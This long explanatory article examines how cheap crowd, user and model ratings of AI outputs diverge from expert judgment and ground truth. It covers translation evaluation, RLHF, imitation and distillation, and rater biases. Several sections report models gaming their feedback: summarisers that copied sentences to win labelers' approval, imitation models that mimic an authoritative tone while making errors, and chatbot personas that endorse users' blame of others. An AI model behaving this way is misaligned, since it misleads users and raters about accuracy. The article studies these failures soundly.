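# When AI Looks Better to Ordinary Raters but Not to Experts: What Cheap Feedback Is Worth

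## What is cheap feedback, and when is a gain only apparent?

Cheap feedback means judgments of AI outputs that cost little each. Crowd workers give it for an hourly wage, ordinary users give it when they vote between two chatbot answers, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can give it for less than a cent per judgment. Developers use these judgments to train and rank language models. Trained professionals cost far more, and they sometimes disagree with the cheaper raters. A new model can look much better than its predecessor to crowd workers while specialists see little change, or while its score against an answer key stays the same.

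### One set of translations, two rankings

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem early because they have relied on human raters for decades. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human scores for competing systems. In 2020, 115 crowd workers scored English translations of Chinese news from 0 to 100. Freitag, Foster and colleagues re-examined nine of those translations in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), eight by machines and one by professional translators. The crowd workers had ranked the human translation last of the nine.

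Freitag and colleagues at Google Research added a second human translation and had six professional translators review the same 2,000 segments, each roughly a sentence long. Three of them read every segment with the whole document in view and marked up to five errors in it. A major error counted 5 points, most minor errors counted 1, and a completely garbled segment counted 25, so lower scores are better. The two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62 points, and the best machine translation averaged 5.03. The human translation that averaged 3.62 came second of ten, though the crowd workers had ranked it last.

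The two exercises differed in method as well as in raters. WMT's crowd workers never saw the Chinese text and compared each translation with an English reference, while the professionals read the original and had to point to every error they penalised. A second test by Freitag and colleagues removes most of these differences by having 70 crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd's averages for all ten translations fell between 4.83 and 5.11, with the human translations ranked second and seventh. The professionals again rated both human translations highest, at 4.34 and 4.29 against 4.03 for the best machine translation. The crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals three, so noise may explain some of the difference in ranking.

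The English-to-German half of the study included a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as they could. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machines, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to check. But WMT's raters for German, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. Their having some training in the subject evidently did not make up for a rating method in which they gave each translation one overall number.

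The choice of rater had already affected a well-known claim about machine translation. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues reported that their system's Chinese-to-English news translations were indistinguishable in quality from professional ones, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the same human and machine translations for 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher, while the researchers gave them a small lead that was not statistically significant. The panel was small, and expertise was not the only factor. In a separate test, professional translators showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but preferred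 the human version (52% to 37%) when they saw whole articles.

Machine translation has since actually caught up with human translation. WMT now prioritizes professional translators over crowd workers as raters, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the WMT campaigns that used the same error-marking method as Freitag's professionals. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs in 2024.

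### Three yardsticks

Cases like these repeatedly use three standards to judge a model's output. Generalist raters are paid crowd workers or ordinary users without training in the subject. Expert raters have professional training in it. Ground truth is an answer that is correct independently of any rater, such as the entry in an answer key. Translation has no ground truth in this sense because one sentence has many good translations, so expert judgment has to be the standard.

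A gain is only apparent when cheap feedback shows an improvement that shrinks or disappears when measured by experts or against ground truth. Machine translation's 2018 parity with human translators was an apparent gain, but its 2024 lead was not, because that lead rests on experts' error counts. Ground truth can also expose an apparent gain. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers rated small models trained to copy ChatGPT as nearly equal to the original, although the copies' accuracy on standard tests had barely changed.

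Calling a gain only apparent does not imply that the raters were wrong about everything. A reader may sensibly prefer a clearer or politer answer, but it is a mistake to treat that preference as evidence of accuracy or skill.

### From judgments to a training target

Developers use cheap feedback to judge finished models and to train models. WMT used it for judging, as does Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. A mistake in judging a finished model produces a wrong ranking, which someone can later correct by asking better raters, but a mistake in training feedback becomes part of what the model learns to do.

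The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. So they asked people about less than 1% of the program's behaviour and trained a second program to predict what people would have preferred in the rest. With language models the method has three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes for the task of summarising Reddit posts.

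The first step is to collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. Developers prefer this to asking for marks out of ten because people are poor at giving consistent fine-grained scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem from early trials. However, a comparison records only which output won, not by how much.

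The second step is to fit a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts it until the numbers account for the raters' choices under the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the rule predicts an even split among raters. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. The formula has no term for whether an output is true, so if raters reliably choose confident answers over correct ones, the best-fitting reward model scores the confident answers higher.

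In the third step, the language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike any the raters saw. The full target is r − β·log(π/π₀), where r is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

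A small number of human choices thus steers a great deal of training. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human judgments for their summarisation models, and in each training run the reward model scored two million outputs, more than thirty per judgment. The human raters, called labelers, significantly preferred the resulting summaries even to summaries written by people. But the models turned out to be "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and some labelers seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier project, later recalled that the labelers rated those summaries high while the researchers rated them fairly low. The researchers were not professional editors, but they had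 defined the task, so this comes close to being an example of an apparent gain within RLHF itself.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a partial precaution in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the training data and did the main evaluation, preferring the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, 85% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data, preferred the InstructGPT models at about the same rate. The model had therefore not merely learned the quirks of the original 40 people, but the result doesn't show whether experts would agree, because the second group came from the same vendors and had not taken the screening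 test.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews later methods related to RLHF. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human rater with another model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses checks such as matching a known correct answer, so it trains on ground truth where the task has it.

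### How to read agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Experts do not necessarily agree more often. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports that dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time about which of two nutrition answers was better, and clinical psychologists 72% of the time about mental-health answers.

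An agreement rate means little until one knows what guessing would produce. Two people who flip coins over two options agree half the time. Ziegler and colleagues offered four options, so guessing gives 25%; the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their labelers on 46% of the summaries. Lopsided verdicts raise the chance level further. Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as acceptable or wrong:

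| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Rater A rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each accepts 85% of everything, so two raters who accepted 85% at random would both accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the answers and both reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance alone yields 74.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

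κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The table bears out the low figure: of the 15 answers that rater A rejected, rater B rejected only 5. Had each rater accepted half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

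*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of language models as judges, calls the difference between the two measures "kappa deflation"; in the example it is 0.58. But kappa can be unstable when nearly all items fall in one category, because chance agreement then comes so close to observed agreement that a handful of items can swing the result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. It is safest to read both numbers along with the split between categories. In the study by Läubli and colleagues, kappa was 0.254 among the professional translators and 0.13 among the researchers, so the experts were more consistent than the non-experts but still far from unanimous.

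Neither number measures correctness. Two raters who overlook the same kind of error will agree about it every time.

### Why developers use cheap feedback anyway

The most obvious reason to use ordinary raters is cost. Gudibande and colleagues paid their crowd workers about $15 an hour in 2023. A year later, Szymanski and colleagues paid lay raters $12 an hour. They gave each dietitian and psychologist a $75 gift card for a survey of 25 comparisons with written explanations, or $3 per comparison.

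Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compared the cost of having different raters mark the errors in 10,000 translated segments. Professional linguists would cost $48,920, native Russian speakers with advanced English and no training in translation about $6,500, and one pass by a language model between $20 and $385. Going by the hours that Popov and colleagues recorded, the linguists cost more than the native speakers because they earned roughly $14 an hour rather than $4 and spent about 21 minutes on each segment rather than 10.

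Speed matters most when training needs many labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to choose between two video clips. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each reading by having contractors rank four to nine outputs to the same prompt at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons of summaries. At the linguists' pace, one person would need more than eleven years of full-time work to make that many, although choosing between two summaries is much less work than marking every error in a translation.

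## What happened when small models were trained to copy ChatGPT?

In early 2023, several academic groups reported that they could build a chatbot nearly as good as OpenAI's for a few hundred dollars. They collected answers from an OpenAI model and used them to fine-tune a smaller model, which means continuing its training on a limited set of chosen examples. The result is called an imitation model.

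Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 52,000 instructions and answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating this data cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' outputs, the five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. They warned that the test was limited and listed some of Alpaca's mistakes. For instance, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

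Two weeks later, *Vicuna* (2023) made a bolder claim. LMSYS, the academic group that later launched Arena, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions, each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, so the headline was "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The scores were also unstable: GPT-4 gave Vicuna 704 when Vicuna's answers were paired with Alpaca's instead of ChatGPT's.

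### The crowd approved and the test scores did not move

Many people in the industry took such results to mean that the big AI companies would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested this. They started with base models, which have learned only to continue text: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Most of their training data came from about 50,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and the rest was ChatGPT answers from a research collection and public chat servers. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They called this broad imitation because they aimed to copy whatever ChatGPT does.

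The human test used 255 prompts that did not resemble the training data. Each crowd worker saw ChatGPT's answer and a copy's answer in random order, then picked the better one or called them equal. Each prompt went to three of the 71 workers, and the majority verdict counted. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so the copy won less than 70% of the time, but the result is still surprising for a 13-billion-parameter model.

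Gudibande and colleagues then ran the models on three tests with known answers: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; HumanEval, a set of programming tasks; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Broad imitation did not raise accuracy on any of them, and adding more imitation data sometimes lowered it. Using larger base models raised accuracy steadily.

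They also tried task-specific imitation. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from the part of Natural Questions reserved for tuning, had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar pairs and trained the same base models on those. The scores on Natural Questions were:

| Extra training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation aimed at such questions | 22 | 27 |

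ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points above the 13B model. Training on the targeted data raised the 13B model's score by 7 points, while training on the conversations that had impressed the crowd lowered it by 5.

Some of the change in scores probably comes from the format of the answers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly, which favours replies of two or three words. The shared conversations taught the models to write at length, while the 6,000 generated pairs taught them to be brief. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks. So the 5-point drop may overstate how much the model forgot. Format explains the lack of any gain less easily, because the models also failed to improve on the exam questions and the programming tasks.

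### What the copies had learned

The small models had learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared their answers with ChatGPT's on several features. To estimate the highest similarity they could expect, they had ChatGPT answer the same prompts a second time.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
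| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The small models learned ChatGPT's tone first. After 20 million tokens of training, 99% of their answers already sounded authoritative, but only half of the answers that should have contained a list did.

One question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT wrote an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary, and most of it was correct. The copy produced the same layout with four confident bullet points. In one of them, it claimed that standard REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", but REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the copy's answer completely inaccurate, but a rater would need some knowledge of reinforcement learning to see that. They blame the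 crowd's verdict on a lack of expertise and time.

GPT-4 did little better than the crowd as a judge. Like the crowd's, its ratings stayed flat as the imitation data grew and rose with the size of the base model. It preferred ChatGPT only slightly more strongly than the crowd did.

Copying ChatGPT's style had some benefits. ChatGPT's developers had trained it to avoid toxic language, and the copies picked that up without any safety training of their own. They also followed instructions far better than the base models, which often strayed from the task. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model express knowledge it gained in pre-training, the long first stage in which it is trained on a large part of the web. Their imitation data amounted to roughly a thousandth of the pre-training data. They also raised a concern, which they credit to others, that training a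 model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess.

### Limits of the 2023 study

Gudibande and colleagues named three weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and widen the gap. They trained models only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, and did not try using ChatGPT to give feedback on a model's own attempts. They also collected their data with simple methods, and more sophisticated selection might have worked better.

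The researchers also left coding and non-English prompts out of the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was reasonable, but such prompts made up about 30% of a small sample of the shared conversations. More importantly, no expert panel rated the 255 pairs of answers, and the researchers did not count the errors in them. The study therefore compares the crowd's opinion of one set of answers with the models' accuracy on different questions. Some of the crowd's approval may have been deserved, since a 13-billion-parameter model can write a good email. The study shows that models can earn strong crowd ratings without gaining knowledge or problem-solving ability, but only specialists or careful fact-checking could have determined how many of the approved answers were wrong.

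### Reasoning turned out to be copyable

The claim that has aged worst is that imitation does little for problem solving. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long working before it answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. This is now usually called distillation: a strong "teacher" model produces the training material for a weaker "student". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the students' scores on tests with known answers, in percent:

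| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The three students in the table started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2023, broad imitation had not improved problem solving in models with 7 billion parameters, but a student of that size now beat OpenAI's standard chat model of 2024 at maths and programming. The gain is real, because it was not measured by crowd ratings. Better base models explain part of it, but DeepSeek also compared two 32B models that both started from Qwen. The one trained only by reinforcement learning on checkable problems scored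 47.0% on AIME, while the student scored 72.6%.

These figures are imprecise because AIME has only 30 questions a year. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that repeated runs of the 32B student scored between 60% and 80% on the 2024 exam, with an average of about 71%. The average was about 57% on the 2025 exam, which appeared after R1's training. R1, the teacher, fell only from 80% to 75%, so the student's skill seems to have carried over less well to new problems.

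One change since 2023 is that small models were trained on the larger models' working as well as their answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measures the effect of the working by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Before this training, the Llama scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on answers alone raised the score to 3.4%, and training on full working raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored 11% after training on answers alone, and including the working added only 1 to 5 points. The initial GSM8K score of below 1% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the required form, so part of the jump may be the same improvement in following instructions that the 2023 copies showed.

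The amount of data matters too, especially for small models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of about 1,000 worked examples. At 7B, the s1K model scored 74% on MATH and 10% on AIME, against 88% and 37% for DeepSeek's student. At 32B, the s1K model matched DeepSeek's student on graduate science questions (60% each) but scored only 37% on AIME, against 83%. Gudibande and colleagues had written that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a more capable base model. Both parts of that claim have held up reasonably well, though they did not foresee that 800,000 samples would soon count as a manageable amount.

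DeepSeek's work also contains the reverse of the 2023 result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, giving it no examples of good answers to copy. R1-Zero nearly equalled R1 on AIME (77.9% against 79.8%) and beat it on graduate science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). But on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges which answers are better, R1-Zero scored 53.6% and R1 scored 92.3%. R1-Zero had much of the skill but lacked the manner, so its preference score understated how well it could solve problems, whereas preference scores had overstated the ability of the 2023 copies, which had the manner without the skill.

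### Facts remain hard to copy

The 2023 finding has held up for factual knowledge. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of DeepSeek's student models and a distilled Qwen model on two sets of factual questions. All five had a lower average score than their base models. Four of the averages fell by a small amount, between 0.4 and 2.8 points. The fifth model, an 8B Llama, fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on the easier set, TriviaQA, and from 7.2% to 3.9% on the harder one, SimpleQA.

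Yao and colleagues had a model compare each reply with the answer key, because requiring an exact match would reject a correct answer that used another name for the same thing. The concern about answer form in the 2023 scores is therefore much weaker here.

Longer reasoning does not restore the missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that in 89% of the cases where the 14B student stopped giving a false answer after reasoning for longer, it had declined to answer. Small students can also pick up the look of reasoning and little else, much as the 2023 copies picked up ChatGPT's bullet points. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves and second-guess their own steps until they reach the length limit without answering, and calls this "formalistic long-time thinking".

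He, Yen and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter student model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. At each word, the student learned partly from the real text and partly from the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible next word. Its reasoning improved faster than with ordinary training, but its recall of facts improved more slowly.

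The reason is that teachers predict the next word confidently in mathematics and instructions, but much less confidently in general text. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most certain, but only 5% of those about which it was least certain. For the hardest of the missing facts, training pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training would.

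The trade-off can be avoided. In the same experiments, distillation from the start of training improved both reasoning and recall. He and colleagues also found that it helps to copy the teacher only where it is confident and learn from the text everywhere else. With a 7B teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. But the method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which Gudibande and colleagues noted are usually unavailable to outsiders, so anyone copying a commercial chatbot has to work with its finished text.

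### How much of China's progress is copying?

In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues called imitation a moderate concern for AI companies and expected firms with a large lead in capability to stay ahead. The US government is now more worried. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

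The strongest version of the claim comes from an unnamed US official, who said in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is now in mainstream industrial use in China but do not show how much of the progress it accounts for.

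In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have made a negligible difference to a new model. Moonshot and MiniMax had far more, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. That is at least a thousand times as much data as Gudibande and colleagues used.

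Developers of open models tend to be sceptical that copying explains most of the gains. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that a teacher's outputs mainly start a new behaviour, which the developer must then build up through a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation's share of final performance is shrinking. Beren (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, makes a similar case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He thinks the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. He also notes that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write down their reasoning, so in a sense they are distilling from people.

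Both sides have an interest in their answer. The US government is trying to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Lambert and Beren work on models that benefit from distillation. DeepSeek's scores support the sceptics on large models and the government on small ones. R1-Zero, trained from a very large base model without any worked examples, scored nearly as high as R1 on AIME. But a 32B model trained the same way scored 25 points lower than the student that copied R1. If that pattern holds generally, distillation explains much more about a cheap small model than about a company's flagship.

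A White House memorandum of April 2026 charged instead that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The 2023 copies drew a similar criticism, but the memorandum treats benchmarks as the measure that overstates a model's ability. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until recently but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes a position between the two. It estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of broad ability several-fold. The savings look far larger on some single tests, such as MATH, which is a reason to distrust any one benchmark. It also notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do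 worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. That fits the 2023 advice from Gudibande and colleagues to put the effort into better base models. Moonshot appears to be doing that alongside any copying. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it is the first openly released model larger than the original GPT-4.

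## Why do generalist raters miss errors, and do more votes help?

Gudibande and colleagues blamed the crowd's approval of the ChatGPT copies on a lack of expertise and time. The copies' authoritative tone may also have contributed. These problems need different remedies. Extra time doesn't help raters who would not recognise the error, and when most raters make the same mistake, adding more of them won't correct it.

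### Missing knowledge

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's suggestions, and how often they corrected an error depended heavily on its type. They corrected slips such as a confused digit 82% of the time, more often than any other type. Other errors involved mixing up market-based and location-based Scope 2 emissions, two ways of counting the emissions from the electricity a company buys. People can catch that mistake only if they know both methods exist.

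*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines chatbot advice for people being harassed or monitored through their devices. Ordinary participants rated the answers that experts had labelled perfect no differently from the flawed ones.

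Participants in the abuse study rated how confident they felt about following the advice and how hard it would be, but not whether it was correct. Similarly, in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated the medical accuracy of chatbot answers, while ten laypeople rated how clear, actionable and trustworthy they were. Such studies show that lay approval is a poor guide to accuracy, but not how many errors laypeople would find if asked to look for them.

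### Too little time to check

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance) than about factual errors (0.64). Checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal, and Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts.

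The workers were paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in an answer to a different question, the workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, although being off-topic didn't make its facts any less true. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it affect their ratings of specific qualities.

More time does not necessarily lead to more checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each later one. They spent about as long on correct suggestions (55 seconds) as on wrong ones (54 seconds), so the wrong ones evidently did not prompt extra checking. Longer times were not associated with higher accuracy, although people slow down when they are unsure, which could hide some benefit.

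### Confidence, length and citations in place of correctness

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors raters notice. They told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable, and hid these instructions from the raters. The three researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

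The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in the models' normal answers, apparently because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers found more. The comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%. Its main weakness is that the "experts" were the researchers who designed the test. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the problem in more than one language.

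Length and citations can mislead raters in the same way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, cast on a branch of Arena. It estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, controlling for which model wrote it. The estimate was 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations, where 0 means no association. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The estimate was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Opening a cited page usually takes no special training, so the voters who rewarded irrelevant citations probably did not check them.

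These figures are correlations, and a longer answer is sometimes better. Length mattered only about half as much to voters when they wanted a simple fact, which suggests that they took the question into account when judging length.

Length and citation count swayed researchers less when they voted on scientific questions. *SciArena* (2025) began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Length had an effect of 0.14 on their votes, and the number of citations only 0.04. Irrelevant or contradictory citations counted against an answer (−0.15). Expertise is not the only difference, because SciArena also stripped the formatting from answers and gave both models the same 30 passages.

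Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and controlled for how much content was unique to each answer. Length then no longer had a significant effect. Answers with more citations were slightly less likely to win, while answers that drew on more varied sources were slightly more likely to win.

### Agreement that sounds like support

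Emotional support replies can't be checked against a correct answer, and a harmful one may be warm and well written. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

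They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours to look for in the replies, and a statistical analysis sorted these behaviours into three groups. Soothing means comforting the person. Reframing means offering another way to see what happened. Endorsing means agreeing with the person's account of who is to blame or what others intended, as in "They clearly don't respect you." Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, used a detailed marking guide to score nearly 9,000 replies.

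Both personas soothed more than the default did. The therapist also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend did the opposite. The friend's extra endorsement came mainly from stating guesses about other people's motives as fact, which it did 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. Its language was not reliably more heated, so the replies that endorsed most did not sound inflammatory.

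Chi and colleagues then compared three kinds of rater on a small set of replies. Two clinically trained raters from their university's counselling programme each marked the same 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults, recruited online, used a simplified version of the marking guide. Each read one post and its three replies, which gave about three lay ratings per reply. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present if both trained raters had marked it, and compared the lay raters' majority judgement with that result.

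| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen's agreement with the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude's agreement with the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share of present behaviours that the lay majority caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Share of absent behaviours that it correctly left unmarked | 59% | 80% | 86% |

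The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 confirmed cases of endorsing. Lay raters also found the three personas about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. They could tell the personas apart to some extent, naming the right one 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They apparently noticed the therapist's manner more easily than the friend's uncritical agreement.

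The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 cases. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 75%, so the lay raters may have been no worse at spotting endorsing than reframing. But the trained raters often disagreed about endorsing, and the 30 cases are the ones on which both agreed. These are presumably the plainest cases, so lay raters might miss more of the subtle ones.

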